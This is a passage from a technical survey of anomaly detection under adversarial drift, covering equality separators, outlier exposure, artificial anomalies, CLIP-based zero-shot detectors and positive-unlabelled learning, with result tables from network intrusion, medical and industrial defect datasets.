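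Lau and colleagues compared networks built from the three types of unit, three versions of Deep SAD and several standard detectors. One of the standard detectors was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and gives a high score to items that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. The table gives average precision, with the chance level for each attack in the first row.

| Detector | Denial of service (seen) | Probes | Privilege escalation | Remote access |
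|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.435 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.220 |
| Two-class SVM | 0.959 | 0.787 | 0.037 | 0.524 |
| Half-space network | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.016 | 0.180 |
| Equality network | 0.974 | 0.717 | 0.045 | 0.510 |
| Radial network | 0.356 | 0.213 | 0.010 | 0.228 |
| Deep SAD, half-space units | 0.955 | 0.766 | 0.100 | 0.447 |
| Deep SAD, equality units | 0.960 | 0.795 | 0.047 | 0.509 |
| Deep SAD, radial units | 0.935 | 0.678 | 0.022 | 0.142 |
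| One-class SVM, all training data | 0.779 | 0.827 | 0.405 | 0.760 |
| One-class SVM, normal data only | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.382 | 0.745 |
| Isolation forest, normal data only | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.039 | 0.438 |

The half-space network detected the seen attack well but did worse than chance on remote access. The equality network did slightly better on the seen attack and much better on remote access, although its remote access result varied a good deal between runs (standard deviation 0.113). The networks' different loss functions don't explain the gap, because the equality network still scored 0.446 on remote access when both used the half-space network's loss function.

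Closed regions don't explain the gap either. Each network had a single hidden layer of 60 units, about half the number of input features, so equality separators could not enclose a region. The strips may have helped simply by flagging items on both sides of the normal data. An older method, the one-vs-set machine, somewhat supports this explanation. It adds a second, parallel boundary to a two-class SVM, so that it also flags items too far on the normal side. This raised average precision from 0.037 to 0.503 for privilege escalation and from 0.524 to 0.610 for remote access, but lowered it from 0.959 to 0.717 on the seen attack.

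On remote access attacks, equality separation was still no better than an ordinary two-class SVM and clearly worse than a one-class SVM. The one-class SVM's scores of 0.779 and 0.760 come from a version fitted to all the training data, including the denial-of-service attacks, as if it were all normal. The version fitted only to normal traffic did better on the attack seen in training and almost as well on remote access.

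When Lau and colleagues fitted an isolation forest to normal traffic alone, it scored 0.964 on denial of service, slightly above the two-class SVM, and 0.960 on probes, the best result for that class. Their conclusion that detectors trained without labels can't compete with a two-class SVM on the seen attack is true of the versions they fitted to all the training data, but not of this isolation forest. On remote access, it was far behind the one-class SVM. The choice of one-class method mattered at least as much as the labels on these data.

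The researchers also trained networks on artificial anomalies, ten times as many as there were training items. This lowered the equality network's average precision on remote access from 0.510 to 0.206 and the half-space network's from 0.180 to 0.139.

### Thyroid disease and damaged products

The medical test used thyroid patients' records, each with 21 features. The seen anomaly was an overactive thyroid, and the unseen one was a condition labelled "subnormal". The equality network scored 0.934 on the seen condition and 0.596 on the unseen one, compared with 0.907 and 0.459 for the half-space network. The equality network had 200 hidden units, more than it needed to close a region, so this result fits the theory better than the network test does. Lau and colleagues did not include a one-class detector, so it is unclear whether the labels helped with the unseen condition.

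The radial network failed on both conditions, with 0.030 on the seen one and 0.082 on the unseen one. A radial unit has the lowest possible closing number, but its output depends on every feature at once. If the output is exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the unit's centre, an item that differs from the centre by 1 in every feature produces an output of 0.14 with two features and less than one in a billion with 21. With 21 features, the slope is also practically zero, so training can hardly move the unit towards the data.

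The radial network also did worse than chance on the seen attack in NSL-KDD. Deep SAD with radial units scored 0.935 on that attack but only 0.142 on remote access. The high score on the seen attack is probably because Deep SAD started from an autoencoder that had already learned useful features. Lau and colleagues suspect that the radial networks got stuck in poor solutions, and they do not rule out radial units for anomaly detection in general.

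The last test used MVTec, a collection of photographs of intact and damaged products. Lau and colleagues chose six kinds of object, with about 300 training images each. A large pretrained vision network, DINOv2, turned each photograph into 1,024 features. For each kind of object, the training data included one type of defect, usually in about ten images, and the test covered only the other types.

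| Object | Half-space | Radial | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.947 |
| Hazelnut | 0.932 | 0.783 | 0.932 |
| Leather | 1.000 | 0.848 | 0.996 |
| Pill | 0.917 | 0.908 | 0.933 |
| Wood | 0.984 | 0.866 | 0.986 |
| Zipper | 0.998 | 0.879 | 1.000 |

The equality separator was ahead for four objects, level for hazelnuts and slightly behind for leather. Most of the gaps were small. The largest gain among types of pill damage was for faulty imprints, from 0.470 to 0.573, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.094. The radial detector did worst for every object, and its average precision was below 0.55 even on its training data.

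These detectors had no hidden layers, so the equality separator was a single strip in a 1,024-dimensional space. Closing the region would have taken 1,024 strips. Only the radial detector had a closed region, and it performed worst. Across these experiments, the ability to form a closed region was a poor predictor of performance, because a detector also has to learn where the normal data are.

### Are one-class detectors immune to adversarial drift?

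Han and colleagues call one-class detectors "immune" to adversarial drift. They treat abnormality as the exact opposite of normality, so they argue that a detector with an up-to-date model of normal data also accounts, in theory, for changes in the anomalies.

The claim is right about training. Let C be the region that a detector accepts and Q the distribution of anomalies in use. The miss rate is then

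miss rate = Q(C)

For a two-class classifier or Deep SAD, C depends on the known anomalies, so outdated examples can leave the boundary in the wrong place. For a one-class detector, C depends only on the normal data, but the miss rate also depends on Q, which changes in adversarial drift.

In the earlier one-feature example, the rule |x| > 2 works equally well for anomalies centred on 4 and on −4, but it misses most of those centred on 1. One-class training therefore protects against anomalies that move to the other side of the normal data, but not against those that move closer to the normal data.

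The NSL-KDD results show the same weakness in real data. Probes and remote access attacks were about equally common in the test, so random guessing would score almost the same on both. The isolation forest fitted to normal traffic scored 0.960 on probes and 0.438 on remote access. If attackers switched from probes to remote access, the forest would become much less useful even if normal traffic stayed the same. The one-class SVM's score would fall less, from 0.849 to 0.745. Likewise, Deep SVDD caught most boots but few shirts in the clothing experiments.

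Known anomalies can also influence a one-class detector that never trained on them. Developers have to choose its features, threshold and settings such as γ, and they may pick whatever catches the most known anomalies. Lau and colleagues note that a validation set contains no information about unseen anomalies, so it can't show whether these choices will work for new ones.

Han and colleagues qualify their claim later in the paper, writing that "the model performance indeed relies on the detection of anomalies". They also tried their system on logs from a power company's control network, where they could count only false alarms because they had no confirmed anomalies. A company with no confirmed anomalies could easily fail to notice that its one-class detector had started to miss attacks.

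## Adding outside data, artificial anomalies and pretrained models

When known anomalies are few and unrepresentative, a developer can supplement them with a large collection of unrelated data, artificial anomalies made by altering normal items, or a network pretrained on images and text from the web. These sources provide some information about what lies outside the normal class, but they don't come from the anomalies that will appear in use.

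### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors to reject a large set of unrelated items, which they call outliers. A detector whose normal class is pictures of house numbers, for example, can train against random photographs from the web. Outlier exposure adds a second term to whatever loss the network already uses:

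average of L(f(x), y) over normal items + λ · average of L_OE(f(x′)) over outliers

The number λ sets how much the outliers count. Most of the detectors in the study began as classifiers that sort normal items into k kinds, such as the digits 0 to 9. The classifier gives each kind a probability, and the detector flags an item if even the highest probability is low. For these detectors, the extra loss is

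L_OE = −(1/k) · [ log f₁(x′) + … + log f_k(x′) ]

This loss is lowest when the network gives all kinds the same probability, so training discourages confident answers about outliers. With ten kinds, the loss is 2.30 if each kind gets 0.1, and 4.15 if one gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each.

In the one-feature example, normal data follow N(0, 1), known anomalies follow N(4, 1), and a two-class classifier misses practically every new anomaly centred on −4. Suppose the developer replaces half of the known anomalies in the training set with outliers spread evenly between −10 and 10. Within that range, the best classifier then labels only values from about −2.35 to 2.01 as normal. It catches 95% of the anomalies centred on −4 and 97.7% of the known kind, while false alarms rise from 2.3% to 3.1%.

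The classifier still misses most anomalies centred on 1, as it did without outliers. Below −10, where there are no outliers, it goes back to labelling everything normal.

Hendrycks and colleagues found large gains from outlier exposure on real data. For a network that sorts small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) into ten kinds, average AUROC on unseen anomalies rose from 0.893 to 0.978, and the false alarm rate at a 95% detection rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For newsgroup messages, with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.977. Two years later, *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported that a method with outlier exposure had the best results on two standard image benchmarks.

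Some of these anomalies may have been less new than they seem. The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from a collection of 80 million web images. The researchers removed every picture that also appears in the CIFAR collections, but other pictures of the same kinds of object could have remained.

Outlier exposure also partly corrected a density model that ranked anomalies as more normal than the normal items. The model had trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.158. Training against outliers raised this to 0.758. AUROC reached 0.995 for artificial coloured blobs, but rose only from 0.524 to 0.685 for photographs of other kinds of object, which resemble the normal class much more closely.

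### How many outliers, and how close

The variety of the outliers matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 of the 80 million images worked almost as well as a much larger sample. When they instead took the outliers for CIFAR-10 from 10 kinds of object, average precision was 0.785, compared with 0.167 for chance. It rose to 0.851 with 30 kinds and 0.853 with 50.

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski (2022) reached an AUROC of 0.793 on an ImageNet benchmark with a single outlier image. That image was well chosen, though, and a developer who doesn't know what future anomalies will look like may not know which image to pick. Liznerski also found that one-class methods depend less than ordinary classifiers on the choice of outliers.

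The outliers used in training don't have to resemble the future anomalies. Training the house-number detector with natural photographs as outliers made it better at flagging emojis. Its false alarm rate when detecting 95% of them fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

Outliers are more useful when they resemble the normal data, because otherwise the network can separate them by a trivial difference. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when the researchers first made the outlier sentences more like the normal ones. Concentrating on the most difficult outliers improved the detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened the detection of images of pure noise.

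Random photographs should therefore help a drone detector reject jeeps and cranes. They should help much less with detecting a faint cloudy patch on a bottle, because learning to tell a bottle from a bus teaches a model little about small flaws in glass. It is also less obvious what would count as a random outlier in network traffic.

Artificial outliers worked less well than real ones in these experiments. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to normal images, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other anomalies. They also tried a generative adversarial network that makes images close to the classifier's boundary. Training with these images raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, and adding real outliers raised it to 0.972. But the test anomalies were mostly pictures of entirely different subjects, which favours training on real photographs.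 A factory looking for small defects needs training outliers that are nearly normal.

### Altering normal items

A developer can make such outliers by slightly altering normal items, for instance by pasting a patch of one bottle onto a picture of another. Researchers who combine these "pseudo-anomalies" with a few labelled anomalies usually call the task open-set supervised anomaly detection, where "open-set" means that the detector should catch unseen classes of anomaly as well as those in its training data.

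Ding, Pang and Shen published DRA, an influential model for this task, in 2022. *IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DRA as learning separate representations of seen, pseudo and residual anomalies. In a bottle factory, the part for seen anomalies would learn from labelled cracks and chips, and the part for pseudo-anomalies would learn from altered pictures of good bottles. The residual part compares an item's features with those of normal reference items. A cloudy patch could raise the anomaly score through either of the last two parts, even if no cloudy patches had been labelled.

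Researchers usually test these models under two protocols. In the "general" protocol, the labelled anomalies are a random sample from all the anomaly classes, so the test contains few or no unseen classes. In the "hard" protocol, the labelled anomalies all come from one class, so the other classes in the test are unseen, and only these results are much use for judging how a model will handle adversarial drift.

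### Choosing the alteration with influence scores

Zhou and colleagues work on time series, such as heart recordings, where the alterations usually applied to images make little sense. For example, reversing part of a heart recording gives a pattern that no heart could produce, and a detector can learn to reject such patterns without learning anything about disease.

Their method, IMPACT, first estimates how each training item z affects the loss on a separate validation set V:

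I(z) = −∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the item's loss changes with the network's weights, ∇L(V) does the same for the validation set, and H measures the curvature of the training loss. Giving the item more weight in training would increase the validation loss if I(z) is positive and reduce it if I(z) is negative, in which case the item is helpful.

IMPACT uses this score in two ways. Items labelled normal that have a positive score are probably unlabelled anomalies, so the method relabels them. To test this, the researchers mixed 2% of anomalies into the training data. The method also selects a few normal items that help only slightly, assuming that they lie near the boundary of the normal class. It moves their internal features in the direction that would increase the validation loss fastest, then labels the results anomalous.

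Zhou and colleagues tested IMPACT on four data sets with several anomaly classes. The table gives AUROC for the full method under both protocols. It also gives AUROC under the hard protocol for two weaker versions, one without the component that learns from artificial anomalies and one that moves the features in random directions.

| Data | General | Hard | Hard, no component for unseen anomalies | Hard, random directions |
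|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen movements | 0.920 | 0.819 | 0.763 | 0.771 |
| Spoken digits | 0.681 | 0.662 | 0.601 | 0.635 |
| Heart recordings | 0.670 | 0.625 | 0.530 | 0.564 |
| Brain recordings of seizures | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.609 | 0.629 |

Under the general protocol, removing the component changed AUROC by no more than 0.003 on any of these data sets. The artificial anomalies therefore helped with unseen classes, as intended, and made almost no difference to seen ones. The direction of the changes used to create the anomalies also mattered. For seizures, random changes raised AUROC by 0.02, while changes guided by influence scores raised it by 0.15.

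The full method beat DRA on all four data sets under the hard protocol. On seizures, DRA fell from 0.725 under the general protocol to 0.577 under the hard one. But some of the difference between the protocols comes from the general protocol having more labels, with ten labelled anomalies for each of several classes. An AUROC of 0.625 for heart recordings is too low to be much use to a hospital.

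The validation set matters because IMPACT uses the loss on it to choose directions. Zhou and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the artificial anomalies reduce this loss, but the guarantee extends to a new kind of seizure only if that kind affects the loss in a similar way. If a validation set included classes that were supposed to be unseen, the test would no longer measure zero-shot generalisation.

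### Defects in machine parts

Artificial anomalies made far less difference when Liang, Zhang and colleagues tested them on industrial parts in *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026). The researchers scanned washers, screws, pins and other parts from production lines, representing each part as about 90,000 points in space. The defects were bulges, hollows, scratches, scars and deformations, which on average covered only 1.2% of a part's points.

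Their detector, Open3D-AD, stores features of normal surfaces in one memory bank and features of anomalies in another. The second bank contains a few real defects and many artificial ones, which the researchers made by deforming small areas of normal parts. To reduce confusion, the detector deletes the anomalous features that lie closest to normal ones. It then gives each location on a new part the score

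α = (1 − γ · s_A) · s_N

where s_N is an adjusted distance to the nearest normal feature, s_A is the same for the nearest anomalous feature, and γ is 0.3. The highest score anywhere on the part decides whether it is defective.

This formula gives higher scores to defects that resemble stored anomalies. Suppose two defects are equally far from normal, with s_N = 1. If one resembles a stored anomaly (s_A = 0.1) and the other resembles none (s_A = 1), the first scores 0.97 and the second only 0.70.

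With five labelled anomalies per class, Open3D-AD had an average AUROC of 0.844 on unseen defects, compared with 0.671 for the better of the researchers' two 3D adaptations of DRA. But a version that used only normal parts already scored 0.831. Adding the bank of real anomalies and enlarging the normal bank raised this to 0.832, adding artificial anomalies didn't change it, and deleting the confusing features raised it to 0.844. Almost all of the advantage over DRA therefore came from the way the detector represents normal surfaces.

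More labels didn't clearly help either. With ten per class instead of five, AUROC for whole parts fell slightly, to 0.827, but the detector located defects better, and AUROC for individual points rose from 0.705 to 0.763.

Normal data were nearly sufficient for machine parts but not for seizures, perhaps because washers of one model are supposed to be identical, while healthy brain recordings vary a great deal. The two methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm that explanation.

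### Modelling several kinds of normal

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, focus more on describing the normal class. Good products may come in several colours or textures, and a single bell curve broad enough to cover them all also covers the gaps between them. The rarest good products may still fall outside the curve and cause false alarms.

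Their method describes normal data as a mixture of bell curves:

p(z) = π₁ · N(z; μ₁, s²) + … + π_K · N(z; μ_K, s²)

Each centre μ represents one kind of normal item, and its weight π measures how common that kind is. The method first groups the features of normal images into K = 32 clusters. It then trains a network to move normal features towards this mixture and known anomalies away from it. An extra term in the loss stops centres from merging. A defect that falls between two kinds of good product should get a high score, but one that looks like an ordinary good product will still get a low score.

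The table compares the method with DRA. Both had ten labelled anomalies in each protocol, so the number of labels doesn't explain the gap between the protocols.

| Images | DRA, general | DRA, hard | Mixture, general | Mixture, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 0.893 | 0.733 | 0.992 | 0.816 |
| Solar cells | 0.845 | 0.766 | 0.962 | 0.832 |
| Surface of Mars | 0.848 | 0.695 | 0.968 | 0.815 |
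| Digestive tract | 0.834 | 0.844 | 0.965 | 0.873 |

On average, the newer method improved on DRA by 0.117 under the general protocol and by 0.075 under the hard one, so the gap between the protocols grew from 0.096 to 0.138. On these data, four years of research improved detection of anomalies like the labelled ones more than detection of new classes. A buyer who saw only the general result for fabric would expect a nearly perfect detector, but it could rank 18% of pairs wrongly when the defects are new.

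Wang and colleagues still create some artificial anomalies alongside the mixture, using CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The comparison with DRA therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling several kinds of normal data.

### Describing damage in words

A pretrained vision-language model lets a developer describe anomalies in words instead of collecting or making examples. The best-known such model is CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. It turns each image or sentence into a list of numbers, with all lists the same length. If an image and a sentence match, their lists should have a high cosine similarity.

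To build a detector, a developer writes one description of a normal object, such as "a photo of a flawless bottle", and one of a damaged object. Call their lists n and d. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ABounD*, compare an image with both descriptions using a formula of this form:

P(damaged | v) = exp(sim(v, d)/τ) / [ exp(sim(v, n)/τ) + exp(sim(v, d)/τ) ]

τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probability. If an image has a similarity of 0.25 to the normal description and 0.27 to the damaged one, and τ is 0.01, the probability of damage is 88%. The factory doesn't need a picture of a cloudy patch to detect one, if the model places such a patch closer to "damaged" than to "flawless".

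Deng and colleagues list results for three such detectors on seven industrial data sets. The detectors had no training images of the products they were tested on. Average AUROC was 0.753 for WinCLIP, 0.824 for AnomalyCLIP and 0.845 for AdaptCLIP. AdaptCLIP's results ranged from 0.960 on one data set of textures to 0.736 on one of metal parts. In industrial use, "zero-shot" means that the normal class is new as well as the anomalies, which makes this test harder in that respect than ordinary adversarial drift.

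A few normal images help. With one good image of each product, Deng and colleagues' own system averaged 0.889 and scored 0.828 on the metal parts. It also uses artificial anomalies, made by changing the features of normal images until they are about equally similar to the two descriptions. These mark the boundary on which the system then trains.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey, *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection*, that systems using language models generalise well mainly because of their pretrained knowledge. A conventional network learns to separate the visual features of the labelled events, while a language model can compare a scene with a rule such as "no fighting". Some of these systems match conventional ones on surveillance video without further training, though they need much more computation.

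### New to the detector, familiar to the encoder

An anomaly class that is missing from a detector's training data may still have appeared in the data used to pretrain the network inside it. Images on the web include broken bottles, torn fabric and rusty screws, often with captions that mention the damage. A developer who has never labelled torn carpets may therefore be using a network trained on many captioned pictures of them. Detecting torn carpets then shows that the network can apply what it learned in pretraining, but it is weaker evidence that the detector will recognise damage that doesn't appear on the web.

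In *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested a detector based on CLIP with 1% anomalies, treating one class of images as normal and the others as anomalous. Its AUROC was 0.823 on noisy photographs of everyday things but only 0.526, barely above chance, on medical scans of organs. Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP had seen huge numbers of natural images in training but few like these scans.

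Liznerski's results fit this explanation. CLIP matched or beat the best earlier detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without any training images, and both datasets mostly show animals, vehicles and other common things.

In a factory, it helps if the pretrained model has already seen similar defects, because a detector that recognises torn carpet is useful however it learned to. But it may not perform as well on a microscope image of a new alloy. Vision-language detectors will probably also do badly when an item is wrong for a reason that the text description leaves out, such as an undamaged screw of the wrong length. They don't apply directly to network traffic, and in 2023 Li and colleagues could not point to a comparable pretrained model for tabular data.

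### A method for a changing normal class

Li and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Centered Representations, addresses normality shift. It judges each item against the others that arrive with it. The simplest version subtracts the average of the batch from each item's features and divides by the standard deviation:

s(xᵢ) = ‖ (xᵢ − mean of batch) / (standard deviation of batch) ‖²

Suppose nine normal flows last 100 seconds each and one attack lasts 200. The average is 110 and the standard deviation is 30, so each normal flow scores 0.11 and the attack scores 9. If a software update makes every flow 50 seconds longer, the scores stay the same, whereas a fixed limit of 140 seconds would flag all ten flows.

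The full method applies this normalisation inside a neural network trained on many related data sets. In each training mixture, 20% of the items come from the other data sets and serve as anomalies, which is a form of outlier exposure. Li and colleagues assume that related data sets are available for training, that items arrive in batches, and that most items in each batch are normal.

The last assumption is risky in security. If six of the ten flows are attacks that last 200 seconds, the average is 160, and each attack scores 0.67 while each normal flow scores 1.5, so the detector ranks the normal flows as more anomalous. An attacker could cause this by flooding the network. When the normal class hasn't changed, comparing new items with a large store of past normal data avoids the problem.

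The method scored 0.811 on the medical scans, where CLIP was close to chance. It also did comparatively well on network traffic recorded from 2006 to 2015. The researchers trained on normal traffic from the first five years and tested on the last two, with 1% anomalies. The method scored 0.625, compared with 0.496 for a one-class support vector machine and 0.346 for Deep SVDD.

Li and colleagues attribute the scores below 0.5 to attackers who make their traffic look more normal. That would be adversarial drift, but normal traffic also changed over those years, and the test doesn't separate the two causes. The researchers also prove that the average loss on new data differs from the training loss by at most a constant times the total variation distance between the two sets of normalised features. They expect this distance to be small but don't prove a limit on it, and an attacker has good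 reason to make it large.

### Artificial anomalies as a guess about the future

Developers who design artificial anomalies have to guess the distribution of future anomalies. Training on artificial dents and pasted rectangles may not help a detector find a new defect that resembles neither. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to earlier methods, whose fixed rules mostly produce variations on known patterns. But their own method needs a validation set, so it also depends on existing data.

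Artificial anomalies can make detection worse if they are a bad guess at what real anomalies look like. In Lau and colleagues' test on network traffic, artificial anomalies made the equality network much worse at detecting remote access attacks. An attacker who knows how a developer makes artificial anomalies can also look for attacks that don't resemble them.

The main reply is that leaving out artificial anomalies doesn't avoid guessing, because two-class classifiers and density level sets also rest on assumptions about future anomalies. With artificial anomalies, the developer can at least inspect the guess, broaden it, and test it on real classes held back from training.

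The guess also doesn't have to match the distribution of future anomalies. In the one-feature example, the outliers were spread evenly over 20 units and the new anomalies were clustered around −4, yet the detector caught 95% of the new anomalies because the outliers only had to move the boundary to the right place. This approach works well for a factory whose new defects arise by accident, but less well for a security team, because attackers can test many variants and keep those that fall where the boundary is still wrong.

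## Learning new anomalies from unlabelled data

Once the drift has begun, the detector's incoming data contains real examples of the new anomalies, mixed with normal items, so developers no longer have to guess what the anomalies look like. If the normal class hasn't changed, they can train a detector to recognise the new anomalies without labelling any of them.

This takes three datasets: labelled known anomalies, unlabelled data from training time, and unlabelled data from after the drift. A security team might use a public list of attacks, last year's traffic log and this month's log. The team doesn't have to collect clean normal traffic, which Kumagai and colleagues say is often unavailable for privacy reasons and takes expertise to identify.

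Learning from unlabelled data is adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation, because the detector trains on the new anomalies themselves. It can't catch the first ones, and many have to accumulate before training works, but the team doesn't have to wait for labels.

### Two subtractions

Suppose last year's log contains 10,000 flows of three kinds: browsing, bursts of tiny packets, and night-time uploads. The team knows that 10% were attacks. In its list of known attacks, 80% are bursts and 20% look like browsing, so the log should contain about 800 malicious bursts and 200 malicious browsing flows. Subtracting these numbers from the log's totals for each kind leaves the normal traffic.

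This month's log also contains 10,000 flows, 10% of them attacks. Normal traffic hasn't changed, so the team can subtract the normal flows it has just calculated, and the remainder must be the new attacks.

| | Browsing | Bursts | Uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's log | 8,300 | 1,250 | 450 |
| Minus 1,000 known attacks | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Leaves normal traffic | 8,100 | 450 | 450 |
| This month's log | 8,300 | 450 | 1,250 |
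| Minus normal traffic | 8,100 | 450 | 450 |
| Leaves new attacks | 200 | 0 | 800 |

An upload is now an attack 64% of the time (800 out of 1,250), although no one has labelled a single upload as malicious. In terms of densities, the two subtractions are

p(x | normal) = [ p_train(x) − π_train · p_train(x | anomalous) ] / (1 − π_train)

p_use(x | anomalous) = [ p_use(x) − (1 − π_use) · p(x | normal) ] / π_use

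Here p_train(x) and p_use(x) describe the two unlabelled logs, and π_train and π_use are their shares of anomalies.

Liu and colleagues' guarantee for new insect species only required subtracting the normal data, because the scientists already had a clean set of known species. Developers with clean normal data can also use *Separate And Learn*, a method from *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024). It first picks out the unlabelled items most likely to be anomalies, then trains a classifier to separate them from labelled normal data. According to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), the first step provably makes few errors, which leads to a guarantee for the final classifier.

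### Positive-unlabelled learning

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on labelled examples of one class, here the known anomalies, and an unlabelled mixture of both classes. It relies on the subtraction of known anomalies, but it doesn't need to estimate any densities, because average losses subtract in the same way. Write L_known(y) for a detector's average loss on the known anomalies if y were the correct label for all of them, and define L_train(y) and L_normal(y) likewise for the old unlabelled data and for normal data. Then

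(1 − π_train) · L_normal(y) = L_train(y) − π_train · L_known(y)

Everything on the right-hand side can be calculated from the available data, so the formula gives the detector's loss on normal items without any items labelled normal.

A large neural network can overfit in a way that makes this formula's estimate of the loss negative, which a true loss can't be. Suppose π_train is 0.1 and the network has memorised the labelled anomalies, so labelling them normal gives an average loss of 1. If labelling the unlabelled items normal gives an average loss of only 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.02 − 0.1 × 1, or −0.08. Hammoudeh and Lowd's *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* takes the absolute value, which turns −0.08 into a penalty of 0.08 and discourages such solutions during training.

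The subtraction also helps when there is no drift. Many detectors treat all unlabelled data as normal during training. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data* that anomalies in the unlabelled data then weaken the effect of the labelled anomalies. To correct for this, they build positive-unlabelled learning into deep anomaly detectors.

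Ordinary positive-unlabelled learning assumes that the labelled anomalies represent the anomalies that occur in deployment. Adversarial drift makes this assumption false, so Hammoudeh and Lowd add the second subtraction.

### The two-step algorithm

Hammoudeh and Lowd's first method starts by training a classifier on the known anomalies and the old unlabelled data. This classifier estimates the probability that each old item is normal. In the example, the correct probabilities are 0.98 for browsing, 0.36 for bursts and 1 for uploads.

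The method then uses these probabilities as weights. The 1,250 old bursts, each with a weight of 0.36, count as 450, the number of normal bursts. The weighted log can therefore be used as a set of normal data.

In the second step, the method trains the final detector on the weighted old log and the new log. It minimises

| L_use(anomalous) − (1 − π_use) · L_normal(anomalous) | + (1 − π_use) · L_normal(normal)

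where L_use is the average loss on the new log and L_normal comes from the weighted old log. The part between the vertical bars is the loss on the new anomalies, and the rest is the loss on normal items.

This version of the second step ignores the known anomalies. Another version includes them, with a number ρ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the detector relies on the new log instead. The labels are still useful if the old attacks continue alongside the new ones, but they only distract the detector if the old attacks have stopped. Hammoudeh and Lowd set ρ to 0.5 in their tests, as a developer who knows nothing about the drift might.

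### One estimate instead of two steps

Errors in the first step carry over into the second. If the first classifier gives malicious bursts a weight of 0.8, the final detector learns that they are normal. Hammoudeh and Lowd's other method avoids the intermediate classifier by substituting one subtraction into the other:

L_normal(y) = | L_train(y) − π_train · L_known(y) | / (1 − π_train)

The method inserts this expression wherever L_normal appears in the two-step loss and trains a single detector on all three data sets at once. The researchers call the result a recursive estimator because one estimated loss contains another. They prove that it approaches the true risk as the data sets grow, if the loss is bounded and the true losses it estimates are above zero. The two-step estimate has a similar guarantee if the first classifier can learn the right probabilities.

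The two-step algorithm usually performed better than joint training in the main experiments. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that the recursive loss used in joint training contains three subtractions, which makes it harder to minimise.

### Tests on digits, photographs and newsgroups

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared these methods with ordinary positive-unlabelled learning. They trained it once with the new unlabelled data and once with both unlabelled sets, and reported the better result. They also tested the method from *Covariate Shift Adaptation on Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Sakai and Shimizu, 2019), which gives more weight to old items of kinds that have become more common.

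The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over 100 runs. The last column is for a classifier trained with correct labels for the new data.

| Known anomalies → anomalies in use | Ordinary | Covariate shift | Two-step, new log only | Two-step, known anomalies reused | Recursive | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd digits → the same | 5.5 | 8.6 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.8 |
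| Digits 7, 9 → all odd digits | 35.1 | 26.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| Digits 1, 3 → 5, 7 | 30.9 | 17.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Planes → planes, cars, ships, trucks | 27.4 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| Cats, dogs → planes, cars | 47.5 | 33.1 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 14.1 | 7.7 |
| Two newsgroup topics → two others | 35.3 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 2.1 |

When the known anomalies were 7s and 9s but the anomalies at test time were all the odd digits, the new methods misclassified 7.1% to 9.4% of items and the ordinary method misclassified 35.1%. When the anomalies changed from cats and dogs to planes and cars, the ordinary method's error rate was 47.5%. Half of the items were anomalies, so labelling everything normal would have given an error rate of 50%.

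Reusing the known anomalies helped when they still occurred in the new data and hurt when they didn't. Reducing the share of anomalies in the old data also helped. In the test with 7s and 9s, a reduction from 50% to 29% lowered the best error rate from 7.1% to 5.3%.

The covariate-shift method has a basic difficulty with new anomalies. In the network example, uploads have become 2.8 times as common, so the method gives old uploads 2.8 times as much weight. But all the old uploads were normal, so the extra weight only makes the detector more likely to treat uploads as normal.

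Without drift, the adaptive methods did worse than the ordinary one, with error rates of 10.0% to 11.6% on the digits instead of 5.5%. The ordinary method relies on the known anomalies, which is appropriate if they are still representative. The adaptive methods are designed to detect a change, and when there is none they may fit random patterns in the new data. Because routine adaptation can increase errors, a developer needs some reason to think that drift has begun before using these methods.

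### Training for AUROC without the new share

Hammoudeh and Lowd's methods need the share of anomalies in both logs. The team may know last year's share from past investigations, but this month's is much harder to know when the new attacks have no labels. In 2024, Kumagai and colleagues derived a loss that needs only the old share. Training with this loss maximises AUROC instead of minimising the error rate.

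For any two datasets A and B, let M(A, B) be the average of σ(s(a) − s(b)) over all pairs of a from A and b from B, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each term is close to 1 if a has a much higher score than b and close to 0 if it has a much lower one. M(new anomalies, normal) is therefore a smooth version of the AUROC, so training can improve it gradually.

The developer has no set of new anomalies, but the new log contains them. Comparing this log with normal data gives

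M(new log, normal) = π_use · M(new anomalies, normal) + (1 − π_use) · M(normal, normal)

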